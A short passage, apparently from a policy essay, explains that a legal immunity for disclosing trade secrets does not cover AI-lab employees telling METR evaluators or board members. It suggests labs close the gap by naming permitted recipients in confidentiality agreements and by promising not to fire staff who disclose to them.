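METR isn't a government body, so this immunity doesn't cover an employee who takes a trade secret to its evaluators without the company's permission. It also doesn't cover telling a member of the company's own board. The Act doesn't forbid employers from firing someone for a protected disclosure, although other whistleblower laws may. A lab can provide some of the missing protection itself by listing its directors and embedded evaluators as permitted recipients in every confidentiality agreement, and by promising not to dismiss anyone for a disclosure to a permitted recipient.
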